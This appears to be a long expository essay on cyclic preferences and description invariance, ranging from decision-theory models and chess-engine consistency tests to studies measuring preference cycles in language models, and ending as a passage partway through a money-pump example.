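An agent can look equally far ahead in every comparison and still have cyclic preferences if the value it gives an option depends on the option's description. Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three jobs. It values job A at 6 and job C at 7. It values job B at 4 when the job arrives as a list of addresses, and at 8 when the job arrives as a map.

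| Choice | Description of job B | Robot's values | Robot picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | List | A 6, B 4 | A |
| B or C | Map | B 8, C 7 | B |
| C or A | None | C 7, A 6 | C |

The robot gives each description a fixed value. It ranks the map of B first, then C, then A, then the list for B, and this ranking is transitive. The cycle appears only when we count the list and the map as one job. Under Broome's rule, we should count them as one because the robot will visit the same addresses either way.

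Description invariance requires that two descriptions of the same situation receive the same value. Breaking it makes a cycle possible but not certain. If the robot had seen the map when choosing between A and B, and the list when choosing between B and C, it would have picked B over A, C over B and C over A, which is a transitive ranking. When only one option has two values, a cycle also requires at least two other options with values between those two. A and C, at 6 and 7, both lie between B's values of 4 and 8. If the robot had valued B at 6.4 from the list and 6.6 from the map, it would have ranked the jobs C, B, A whichever description it saw.

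### Recognising that two descriptions match

The robot could avoid the cycle by noticing that the list and the map describe the same job and using one value for both. Some matches are easy to check. Here are two rules for when a van can reach an island:

1. It must be a weekday or the ferry must be running, and it must be a weekend or the bridge must be open.
2. Either it is a weekday and the bridge is open, or it is a weekend and the ferry is running.

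The two rules always agree, because both require only that the bridge is open on weekdays and that the ferry is running at weekends.

For longer rules, a program can try every combination of conditions, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra yes-or-no condition, as the number of plans did in Camara's product menus. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program can determine whether any two given rules are equivalent, because such a program could also be used to solve 3-SAT, the problem behind Camara's hardness results. We could use it to compare a list of clauses with an impossible rule, such as "the bridge is open and the bridge is not open". The two are equivalent exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies every clause.

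Computer programs are even harder to compare, because no method works for every pair, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a second program runs some program X, ignores its output, and prints 0 once X stops. This second program does the same thing as a program that just prints 0 if and only if X stops. A program that could always tell whether two programs do the same thing could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

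Despite these results, an agent can still recognise many matches. It could also satisfy description invariance by valuing every rule equally. But if an agent gave two rules the same value exactly when they matched, anyone could check for a match by comparing the values. If P ≠ NP, an agent that works in polynomial time must therefore sometimes give matching rules different values, or give the same value to rules that don't match. Only the first fault can cause a cycle like the robot's.

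### Choosing without knowing every implication

An agent is logically omniscient if it knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) illustrates this with a choice between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, a logically omniscient agent would know that the box contains $200, but a real person would not.

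A small change to the amounts produces a cycle. Suppose an agent maximises expected money and treats all ten possible digits as equally likely. It values the box at 0.9 × $200, or $180, so it prefers $190 in cash. When someone later offers it the same box labelled "contains $200", it prefers the box to $195. It also prefers $195 to $190. This is the robot's cycle again, with values of 180, 190, 195 and 200 instead of 4, 6, 7 and 8. The agent's estimate of $180 was sensible, given that it couldn't work out the digit.

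Standard expected utility theory cannot describe this agent. It represents uncertainty as a set of possible states of the world, each logically consistent. Information rules out some of these states. Logically equivalent pieces of information rule out the same states, so they must lead to the same choices. Savage acknowledged in 1967 that his theory required people to act on all the implications of what they knew. He was inclined to think that any attempt to improve it in this respect would lead to paradox.

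Lipman relaxes the theory by adding "impossible" worlds, such as one in which the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1. Lipman infers which worlds to add from the agent's choices. If the agent prefers $100 to the box, it must think the box could be empty. With these extra worlds, expected utility can represent the agent's choices even when the agent responds differently to equivalent information. For each piece of information, a utility function still represents the agent's preferences, so a cycle can occur only if the information changes between comparisons.

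The theory does not require an agent to have sensible preferences after receiving impossible information. Lipman gives the example of being told that the first of three envelopes holds $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first. Nobody can be expected to choose well between envelopes described this way.

Lipman's theory also excludes some agents that have a fixed amount of time for each problem. The theory requires that if X is at least as informative to an agent as Y, and Y is at least as informative as Z, then X is at least as informative as Z. Suppose an agent has time for only one step of reasoning, and in one step it can deduce Y from X or Z from Y. If it learns only X, it runs out of time before it reaches Z. This agent violates the condition, as many bounded agents would.

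### Descriptions as the objects of choice

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) starts from descriptions instead of states. In this theory, an agent chooses between simple programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares of IBM; otherwise buy 100 shares of Google". Two programs can have the same effect in every circumstance and still be different options for the agent.

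They apply the theory to a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues on treatments for lung cancer. One group of people read how many patients out of 100 would survive:

| Time | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

Another group read how many would die: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. In the first group, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% in the second.

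Blume and colleagues use a list of axioms to represent what an agent takes for granted. One axiom might be that 68 patients out of 100 are alive exactly when 32 are dead. An agent with all axioms of this kind must treat the two versions of the medical choice as equivalent, but an agent without them may treat the versions differently.

In both cases, the agent's preferences between programs are transitive. The theory's main condition is a form of cancellation, which compares two lists of the same options in different orders. For the lists A, B, C and B, C, A, it requires that if the agent considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it does not strictly prefer C to A. Blume and colleagues prove that cancellation in its basic form is equivalent to transitivity plus the trivial requirement that every option is at least as good as itself.

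The delivery robot fits this theory if it has no axiom linking the list to the map. It then treats job B as two separate options, so it has four options instead of three and ranks them consistently. Only someone who knows that the list and the map describe the same job can see the cycle. The robot's choices are still wrong by its designer's standard, because job B is worth the same however the customer describes it.

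The basic version of the theory still requires the agent to be indifferent between any two programs that ordinary logic makes equivalent, given its axioms. For example, replacing "if the bridge is open" with "if it is not the case that the bridge is not open" must make no difference. For long conditions, this again requires the agent to recognise equivalences that are hard to find. Blume and colleagues therefore also adapt their results to allow impossible worlds like Lipman's.

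### Dividing events into smaller ones

A description can also change an agent's probabilities by dividing the possibilities differently. Ahn and Ergin (2010), in *Framing Contingencies*, model an agent whose beliefs depend on this division. The agent gives each event E a weight ν(E). If a description divides the possibilities into events E₁ to Eₙ, the agent's probability for Eᵢ is

P(Eᵢ) = ν(Eᵢ) / [ν(E₁) + … + ν(Eₙ)].

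The weights need not add up. For example, the weight of "surgery" may differ from the combined weight of "back surgery" and "other surgery", so a customer might pay more for an insurance policy that lists the two separately, even though it provides the same cover.

In the 2007 working version of the article, Ahn and Ergin illustrate the model with a mistake by the mathematician Jean d'Alembert. He argued that the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin was 2/3. He counted a head on the first toss, a head only on the second, and no heads as three equally likely possibilities. But the first contains two outcomes, heads then heads and heads then tails. Counting them separately would have given him the correct answer, 3/4.

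Giving equal weight to every listed event can also produce a cycle. Suppose an agent does this and maximises expected money. It can take either of two bets on two coin tosses, or $5.50 in cash.

| Option | Two heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet F | $10 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Bet G | $9 | $8 | $7 | $0 |
| Cash | $5.50 | $5.50 | $5.50 | $5.50 |

As in Ahn and Ergin's model, the agent divides the possibilities only as finely as it needs to describe both options. To compare F with the cash, it needs only two events, "at least one head" and "no heads". It gives each a probability of 1/2, values F at $5 and takes the cash. To compare either option with G, it needs all four outcomes. It then values F at $7.50 and G at $6, so it prefers F to G, and G to the cash. Its preferences therefore form a cycle.

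The agent could prevent this by keeping each option's division the same in every comparison. F would then always be worth $5, the cash $5.50 and G $6. The ranking would be transitive, but the agent would choose G over F, even though F pays at least as much as G in every outcome. Kopylov (2015), in *Framing in Expected Utility and Ambiguity Models*, draws the same distinction in general terms. If beliefs depend on the division that a single option requires, the agent can violate monotonicity, the principle that it should not reject an option that is at least as good in every outcome. If they depend on the pair being compared, the agent's choices are inconsistent with transitivity. Always using all four outcomes would avoid both problems here, but it takes more work.

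Ahn and Ergin also prove that an agent whose choices depend on the description must have a cycle somewhere. They assume that its preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility under each description, and that it can face every finite division of the possibilities. Under these assumptions, if an agent has no cycles across descriptions, its choices must fit a single set of probabilities that doesn't depend on the description. The theorem doesn't show how often an agent will meet a cycle. Because some cycles are unavoidable, their model of such agents forbids only cycles among certain simple bets.

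Knowing a subject well may make people less sensitive to such divisions. Ahn and Ergin cite a 2005 study by Fox and Clemen, who asked business students at Duke University to estimate the probabilities of different salary ranges for recent graduates. Dividing the ranges more finely greatly changed the students' estimates for Harvard law graduates but had much less effect on those for Duke business graduates.

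### What an agent can learn in the limit

An agent that keeps thinking might eventually give matching descriptions the same value. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proved a result of this kind for probabilities. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities every day while a slower process produces proofs. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise.

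Suppose a share in a statement costs 40 cents, and a share in its double negation ("it is not the case that the statement is false") costs 60 cents. The two are logically equivalent, so a trader can profit from the difference. One trading strategy in the paper buys the cheaper share and sells the more expensive one, in amounts equal to the price gap in dollars. Here the gap is $0.20, so the trader buys 0.2 of the cheaper share for 8 cents and sells 0.2 of the other for 12 cents. Whether or not the statement is true, the payoffs of the two shares cancel, and the trader keeps 4 cents.

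A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses are limited but its possible profits are not. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader using a polynomial-time strategy can exploit. If the 20-cent gap kept returning forever, the trader would earn 4 cents each time and its profits would be unlimited. The gap must therefore shrink towards zero. Garrabrant and colleagues show that every price converges to a limit and that these limits obey the laws of probability, so equivalent statements have the same price in the limit.

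A logical inductor also learns to recognise patterns long before it sees the proofs. Suppose a polynomial-time program lists infinitely many provable statements, each saying that two particular descriptions match. For every large enough *n*, the inductor will give the *n*th statement a probability close to 1 by day *n*, even if proving it would take far longer.

We can't tell from the theory when that day will come. If the 20-cent gap lasted for the first million days and then disappeared, the trader would make a total of $40,000. This profit is finite, so the prices would not count as exploitable. The definition therefore permits any finite period of inconsistency. Garrabrant and colleagues add that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, has poor bounds on how quickly it converges, and does not make decisions.

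Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply similar ideas to an agent that does make decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory has two requirements:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
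- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round, one option pays 0.6 and the other pays a distant binary digit of π. The agent can't calculate these digits in time, and they look like coin tosses to it. One hypothesis always recommends the sure option and promises a reward of 0.6. The option always pays that amount, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and from some round onwards it must estimate its reward to be at least 0.6. The agent's average reward must then match these estimates. Betting on the digits would earn only 0.5 on average, so the agent must learn to take the sure option in almost every round.

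Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, hypotheses bid for control of the decision by promising a reward. The winner pays what it promised and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that the agent can test it again later.

If each round has at least one option with a guaranteed reward, and the agent can identify it efficiently, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least the average of these guarantees. In this sense, the agent is immune to schemes for extracting money. For example, if the agent could always refuse to trade and keep a reward of 0.6, no sequence of trades could hold its long-run average below 0.6.

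The guarantee places little constraint on any particular choice. An agent that earned nothing in its first 1,000 rounds would lower its average over a million rounds by at most 0.001. It could even keep making mistakes forever, as long as they became rare enough. The theory also doesn't require matching descriptions to have the same value in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether they could strengthen it to provide the kind of coherence that logical inductors have. They also argue that no theory could specify the best way for an agent to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem, so their requirements concern learning over many decisions.

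### Chess programs and rotated boards

Tests show that even very strong chess programs can break description invariance. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays better than any human. Nobody could check its evaluations directly, so the researchers looked for pairs of positions that should have the same value. If the program gives the two positions very different scores, at least one score must be wrong.

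In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. In any position, swapping the colors and mirroring the board doesn't change the prospects of the player whose turn it is. Playing the only legal move also shouldn't change the evaluation, since the player had no alternative. Leela's scores range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Change | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
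|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Exchange the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Large differences were rare, but in the most extreme cases, rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's estimated chance of winning by up to 69%. Random noise can't explain these differences, because the researchers ran Leela in a mode that always gives the same answer to the same input.

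The figures for rotated boards are not directly comparable with the others. The researchers generated these positions artificially, and positions without pawns are rare in master games. They also made seven changes to each board and recorded the largest difference, which gave the program more chances to fail.

More search reduced failures, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela examine eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. If the same trend continued, cutting failures by 99% would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as much search. An algorithm that deliberately looked for failures, by gradually altering positions to make the scores disagree, found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. Stockfish, another leading chess program with a different search method, also failed some tests of every type.

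Leela's scores differed because it evaluated each orientation separately and did not check whether they matched. Computational hardness does not explain these failures, since a board has only eight orientations and a program could easily convert them all to a standard one before scoring the position. The hardness results explain why no agent can find every match between descriptions, but an agent may also miss matches that take almost no computation to find.

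The researchers compared scores and did not look for preference cycles. A cycle would require two other positions with scores between those of the two orientations, and the program would have to be given different orientations in different comparisons. A gap of 0.5 is easily wide enough for such positions. In an ordinary game, the board keeps the same orientation throughout, so this particular cycle would not arise.

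The tests took place in 2023 and also covered language models, whose forecasts changed with the wording of a question.

### One description for two situations

Learning programs can have the opposite problem, in which two different situations share a description. Suppose two junctions look identical to a delivery robot's sensors, so it must turn the same way at both. Turning right at the first junction delivers 5 parcels. Turning left leads to the second junction, where turning right delivers 10 parcels and turning left delivers none. The robot's only policies are "always right", which delivers 5, and "always left", which delivers none.

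Q-learning estimates the long-term reward of each action. It updates the estimate for an action by adding the immediate reward to the estimate for the best next action. When the robot turns left at the first junction, the update uses the estimate for turning right at the second. But a robot that turns left at the first junction will also turn left at the second, so the estimate for turning left is too high.

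Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018), call this error delusional bias. It arises when a program estimates values with a formula whose limited flexibility rules out some combinations of actions. In each update, the program chooses the best next action without checking whether it could combine that action with those chosen in other updates. Lu and colleagues found that this can produce inconsistent or even conflicting estimates, and can prevent learning from settling down.

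As with outdated subgoals, these conflicts can create a preference cycle only if the robot uses estimates from different stages of learning in different comparisons.

Lu and colleagues' solution keeps track of which actions the program can combine. Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) point out in *ConQUR* that earlier methods of this kind required an exhaustive search and a table of separate values. They developed methods for large neural networks that need less computation. One method adds a penalty during training when the values the network is learning depend on actions it could not combine. Another trains several networks at once, each based on different assumptions about later actions. Both methods are meant to reduce the bias, but neither guarantees fully consistent estimates.

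## Cycles measured in language models

Developers train today's language models to predict text, then adjust them towards answers that people or other models rate highly. They don't write a global utility function into the models, so when a model's choices form a cycle, we have no designer's standard for identifying the wrong choice, unlike with the delivery robot. If a model finds joke A funnier than B, B funnier than C and C funnier than A, there may be no correct order for the three jokes.

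Factual questions come closest to the robot's situation. Cities have one true order by population, so a model whose answers form a cycle has made at least one mistake. The cause may be missing information rather than limited computation, since a model that never learned a city's population can't recover it with more computation.

### Cities, isotopes, jokes and moral dilemmas

In September 2026, Chawla and colleagues reported a test of seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models compared every pair of items in four sets of 50:

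- US cities: which has the greater population?
- Radioactive isotopes: which has the longer half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay?
- Jokes: which is funnier?
- People in the path of a runaway car: which one should it sacrifice? These came from the Moral Machine, an experiment that had put such dilemmas to human participants.

A model might favour whichever option comes first, or respond to how the question is worded. The researchers therefore showed each pair in both orders and with four different wordings, labelled the options with random letters, and asked each question repeatedly.

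Chawla and colleagues then tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain the answers. If the noise is the same for every pair, the chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their scores, and it never falls as the gap grows. They used each item's average win rate as a stand-in for its score and fitted the best curve relating the gap to the chance of winning, with the constraint that it never falls. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and measured how far each set broke strong stochastic transitivity. The models' real answers nearly always broke it by significantly more than the simulated answers did.

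When the researchers repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order, the excess appeared in all of them, so it was not a side effect of pooling. The typical excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Because average win rates only approximate the scores, the smallest excesses may mean little.

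Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the models' choices, but their test supports a narrower conclusion because it assumes equal noise across options. Suppose a model estimates the populations of cities A and B at about 600,000 and 550,000, with typical errors of 10,000, and city C at about 500,000, with a typical error of 200,000. If the errors are normally distributed, the model picks A over B as the larger city almost every time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 69% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to pick A over C almost every time. The model fails this test badly, even though it has a single ranking and its majority choices follow that ranking.

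A majority cycle is stronger evidence, and Chawla and colleagues describe one. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Unequal noise around a single ranking can't produce this pattern if the noise has a median of zero. The researchers do not report how many such cycles they found.

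### How consistent orderings combine into a cycle

One proposed explanation is that a model switches between several orderings, each consistent on its own. Voting shows how this can produce a cycle. Suppose three committee members rank three sites for a new school.

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hill | Park | River |
| Ben | Park | River | Hill |
| Cleo | River | Hill | Park |

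Ana and Cleo prefer Hill to Park, Ana and Ben prefer Park to River, and Ben and Cleo prefer River to Hill. Each site loses to another by two votes to one, although every voter has a consistent ranking. A language model that used each of these rankings for a third of its answers would have the same cycle in its majority choices.

The cycle disappears if the model uses one ranking for more than half of its answers, because that ranking then determines the majority choice for every pair. Two rankings therefore cannot produce a majority cycle unless something else also varies.

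Chawla and colleagues' mixture model treats each answer as the result of three steps:

1. The language model draws one of up to five orderings, each with a fixed probability.
2. With some probability, it ignores the ordering and tosses a coin. This allows for models that decline to choose between two options and pick at random.
3. Otherwise, it picks item *i* over item *j* with probability e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ), where θᵢ and θⱼ are the items' scores in that ordering. For example, an item that leads by 2 points wins 88% of the time.

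The estimate of how many orderings each model used gives less weight to rare ones. Two equally common orderings count as 2, but two orderings used 90% and 10% of the time count as about 1.4.

| Model | City populations | Isotope half-lives | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.99 | 4.08 | 4.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.18 | 1.99 | 3.86 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.86 | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
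| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On factual questions, the extra orderings often came from confusion about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its most common ordering. The model resembles the robot that bases each decision on a new guess about the traffic. But a single ordering doesn't imply knowledge. Chawla and colleagues suggest that some models had one ordering of half-lives because they had learned too little about them to be confused in several ways.

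On the moral dilemmas, orderings could reflect different values. The human participants' answers fitted three orderings. The most common, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's answers fitted only one ordering, which resembled the most common human one, but its judgements of jokes required about three.

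To check that the extra orderings were not just fitting noise, the researchers hid one-fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the hidden answers from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas.

Better predictions don't prove that the orderings exist inside the model. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish several orderings from noise that affects several items together. In tests on simulated data, their method worked worse with five orderings, so the estimates close to 5 are the least certain.

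The mixture model also leaves some of the reported results unexplained. Gemma 4 31B failed the test of a single noisy ranking on all four tasks, yet the mixture model assigned it only one ordering on three of them. OLMo 3 7B had the largest reported excess on half-lives, 7.7 points, and was also assigned only one ordering. A single ordering with the noise described above always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so these failures must have another cause. An obvious candidate is that some pairs are harder to compare than others.

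### Tversky's gambles and moral principles

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) found very few cycles in an earlier test, reported in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. They gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models five sets of gambles, three of which came from Tversky's experiments. They wrote each gamble in six formats, such as "7/24" or "29.17%" for the chance of winning, and collected 60,000 choices.

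For each model, set and format, the researchers tested weak stochastic transitivity and whether a mixture of consistent rankings could explain the choices. Of the 600 tests, 11 gave substantial evidence of a failure, and only one of those was a test of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 involved Meta models trained to chat or follow instructions, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 used the format that combined percentages with dollar signs.

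These results don't show that the models had sensible preferences, because Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of presentation. A model that always picked the first gamble would appear to choose each gamble half the time, and would pass both tests.

A test of newer models found many more cycles. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. The researchers used six groups of acts, from most to least severe, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. Before a model writes its answer, it assigns a probability to each possible first word or symbol. The researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly, so they did not need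 to repeat the questions.

| Model | Sets with one majority order | Sets with a majority cycle | Sets that fit a mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Majority cycles appeared in 24 of the 60 sets. GPT-5.2 had two, one in each order of presentation, and both involved the same three acts: a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy comparing a woman to her overweight bulldog, and a former general announcing that he would never buy American products. A simple preference for the first or second option therefore doesn't explain the cycle. DeepSeek's judgements of these acts were also cyclic in both orders.

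Presentation order affected many other results. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the order changed the cycles or the ranking of the principles. In one group, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst act in one order and the second least bad in the other.

The last column of the table shows that only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of consistent orderings, which is evidence against the mixture explanation. The noise in Chawla and colleagues' model can't account for the other 47. Each noisy answer in that model is equivalent to drawing a consistent ordering from a wider range, so every set of probabilities the model can produce fits some mixture.

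But the test is very strict. Because of the triangle inequality, a model that picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time fails if it picks A over C only 97% of the time. In one set, Llama 4 followed a single order at least 90% of the time on every pair and still failed. The result shows that a mixture rarely describes these models' choices exactly, but it may often approximate them well.

Wasson and colleagues also show that averaging over different questions can change the result. After they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had one majority order and fitted a mixture, including Gemini, although none of its separate sets had fitted one. Averaging can also create a cycle. In one of their examples, one set of choices follows the order *x*, *y*, *z* and another follows *y*, *z*, *x*. On average, *x* beats *y* 55% of the time, *y* beats *z* 75% of the time and *z* beats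 *x* 55% of the time.

All five models answered without reasoning first. The cycles show that no single ranking fits all the majority choices, but they don't show which choices were mistakes, because the acts had no agreed order of wrongness.

### Why cycle rates for judges differ

Developers often use language models as judges that compare other models' answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Although GPT-4o had the fewest cycles, it agreed with human preferences only slightly more often than the other two, 69% of the time compared with 68% for each of them.

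Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found intransitive judgements in 10.8% of samples for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B. These studies counted different things, so their figures can't be used to rank models across studies.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Sets of five gambles with substantial evidence against weak stochastic transitivity | 1 of 300 |
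| Wasson and colleagues | Sets of seven acts with at least one majority cycle | 24 of 60 |
| Jahan and colleagues | Cycles among "testable" triples of answers | 4.7% to 15.3% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Samples in which the judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C | 7.6% to 10.8% |

The size of the set affects the measured rate of cycles most. Seven acts contain 35 triples, and a set counts as cyclic if any of its triples is cyclic. Wasson and colleagues found 39 cyclic triples out of 2,100, spread across 24 of their 60 sets. The rate is therefore 40% if we count sets and about 1.9% if we count triples.

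Leaving out some triples also changes the measured rate of cycles. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable if B beats both A and C, because comparing A and C can't complete a cycle. A judge that chose at random would produce cycles in 25% of all triples, but in 33% of those left after excluding the quarter in which B beats both.

Studies also differ in what they count as a failure. Tripathi and colleagues counted it as a failure when a judge preferred A to B and B to C but called A and C equal, although those preferences don't form a strict cycle. Song and colleagues counted a failure only when the data gave substantial evidence for it.

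Noise also affects cycle rates. Jahan and colleagues asked each question three times, at a setting that makes verdicts nearly repeatable, and took the majority verdict, which removes some of the chance cycles that would appear if each question were asked once. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo ranks answers less consistently when they are similar in quality, so a judge's cycle rate also depends on which answers researchers choose to compare.

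### Do preferences become more coherent with scale?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim that larger models have more coherent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then calculated the probability that a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle. This probability fell sharply as models became larger and more capable, and was below 1% for the largest.

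The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In their formula, every outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and its own amount of noise σ(*x*), and the model picks *x* over *y* with probability

p(*x*, *y*) = Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)]),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula fitted larger models better. From this and other tests, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

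This formula gives each outcome its own noise, so it allows the pattern in the three-city example, where the model was unsure about only one city. It is therefore consistent with failures of strong stochastic transitivity, such as those Chawla and colleagues found. But majority cycles conflict with it, because it implies that the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time.

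The falling cycle rate partly reflects greater decisiveness. Suppose a model's majority order is A, B, C and it follows this order 60% of the time on each pair. If its errors are independent, the chance of a cycle is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. If it follows the order 99% of the time, the chance falls to just under 1%. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive, and that different framings of a question changed their answers less. A small model that always chose the first option would have a cycle rate of 25% on their measure, because they combined both orders of presentation. A larger model could therefore produce fewer cycles because it no longer favors the first option or because it chooses more consistently, without having better-ordered values.

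The most direct criticism comes from Ajayi and colleagues, who point out that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, and argue that coherent values should also predict choices about new cases. They built ladders of improved and worsened statements, starting from the same list of outcomes. To avoid blaming models for badly built ladders, they kept only 100 of the 146. One requirement was that GPT-5.5 agree with a ladder's order at least 95% of the time.

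Ajayi and colleagues found that larger models were not always more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning, and the smallest model with reasoning passed more often than both larger ones without it. The researchers suggest that the methods developers use to train small models from larger ones may make the small models more coherent.

However, one stray answer could make a model fail their main measure, because each version faced a rival statement only 20 times. Both studies may be right about what they measured. In random triples from a varied list, most outcomes are probably far apart in value, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together.

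Other studies give mixed support to the claim about scale. Tripathi and colleagues' larger judge made fewer intransitive judgements than the smaller one. Gemma 4 31B needed fewer orderings of the moral dilemmas than the older Gemma 3 12B. But Qwen 3.6 35B, the largest model that Chawla and colleagues tested, needed almost three orderings, and its excess failures of the strong condition on that task were about as large as those of Gemma 3 12B.

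Two studies of 2026 models seem to reach opposite conclusions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted one utility ranking per topic (religion, animals, countries and policy) to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and the models also passed transitivity checks.

A ranking can predict this well even if some preferences are cyclic. If the 5.6% of wrong predictions came from independent errors spread evenly over all pairs, about 5% of triples would be cyclic. There could be almost no cycles if the errors affected only neighbouring outcomes in the ranking, because swapping two neighbours produces a different ranking.

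Some AI agents work out what a user wants by asking a language model questions such as how much the user would pay for an item, then fit a utility function to the answers and act on it. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, asking for numbers instead of choices. The models' answers had large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce.

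These findings are compatible, because consistent amounts are a stronger requirement than consistent choices. Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay $30 more for flight A than for B, $20 more for B than for C, and $80 more for A than for C. These estimates rank the flights A, B, C without a cycle, but the first two differences add up to $50, not $80. An agent that only had to pick a flight could rely on the ranking. An agent that had to decide whether flight A was worth an extra $60 over flight C would get a yes from the direct estimate and a no from the sum of the two smaller differences.

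## What cycles cost and how ordinary choices can be made consistent

An agent with cyclic preferences loses nothing until something leads it through the cycle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example set in 1955 in which a professor holds contract A and a corrupt dean can exchange it for either of two others.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
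| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The professor chooses the more prestigious post when the salaries differ by $500, and the better-paid post when they differ by $1,000. Like the purchasing program's threshold rule, this produces a cycle in which the professor chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. The dean charges $20 each time the professor exchanges one post for another.

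1. The professor swaps A for C, which pays much more, and has now spent $20.
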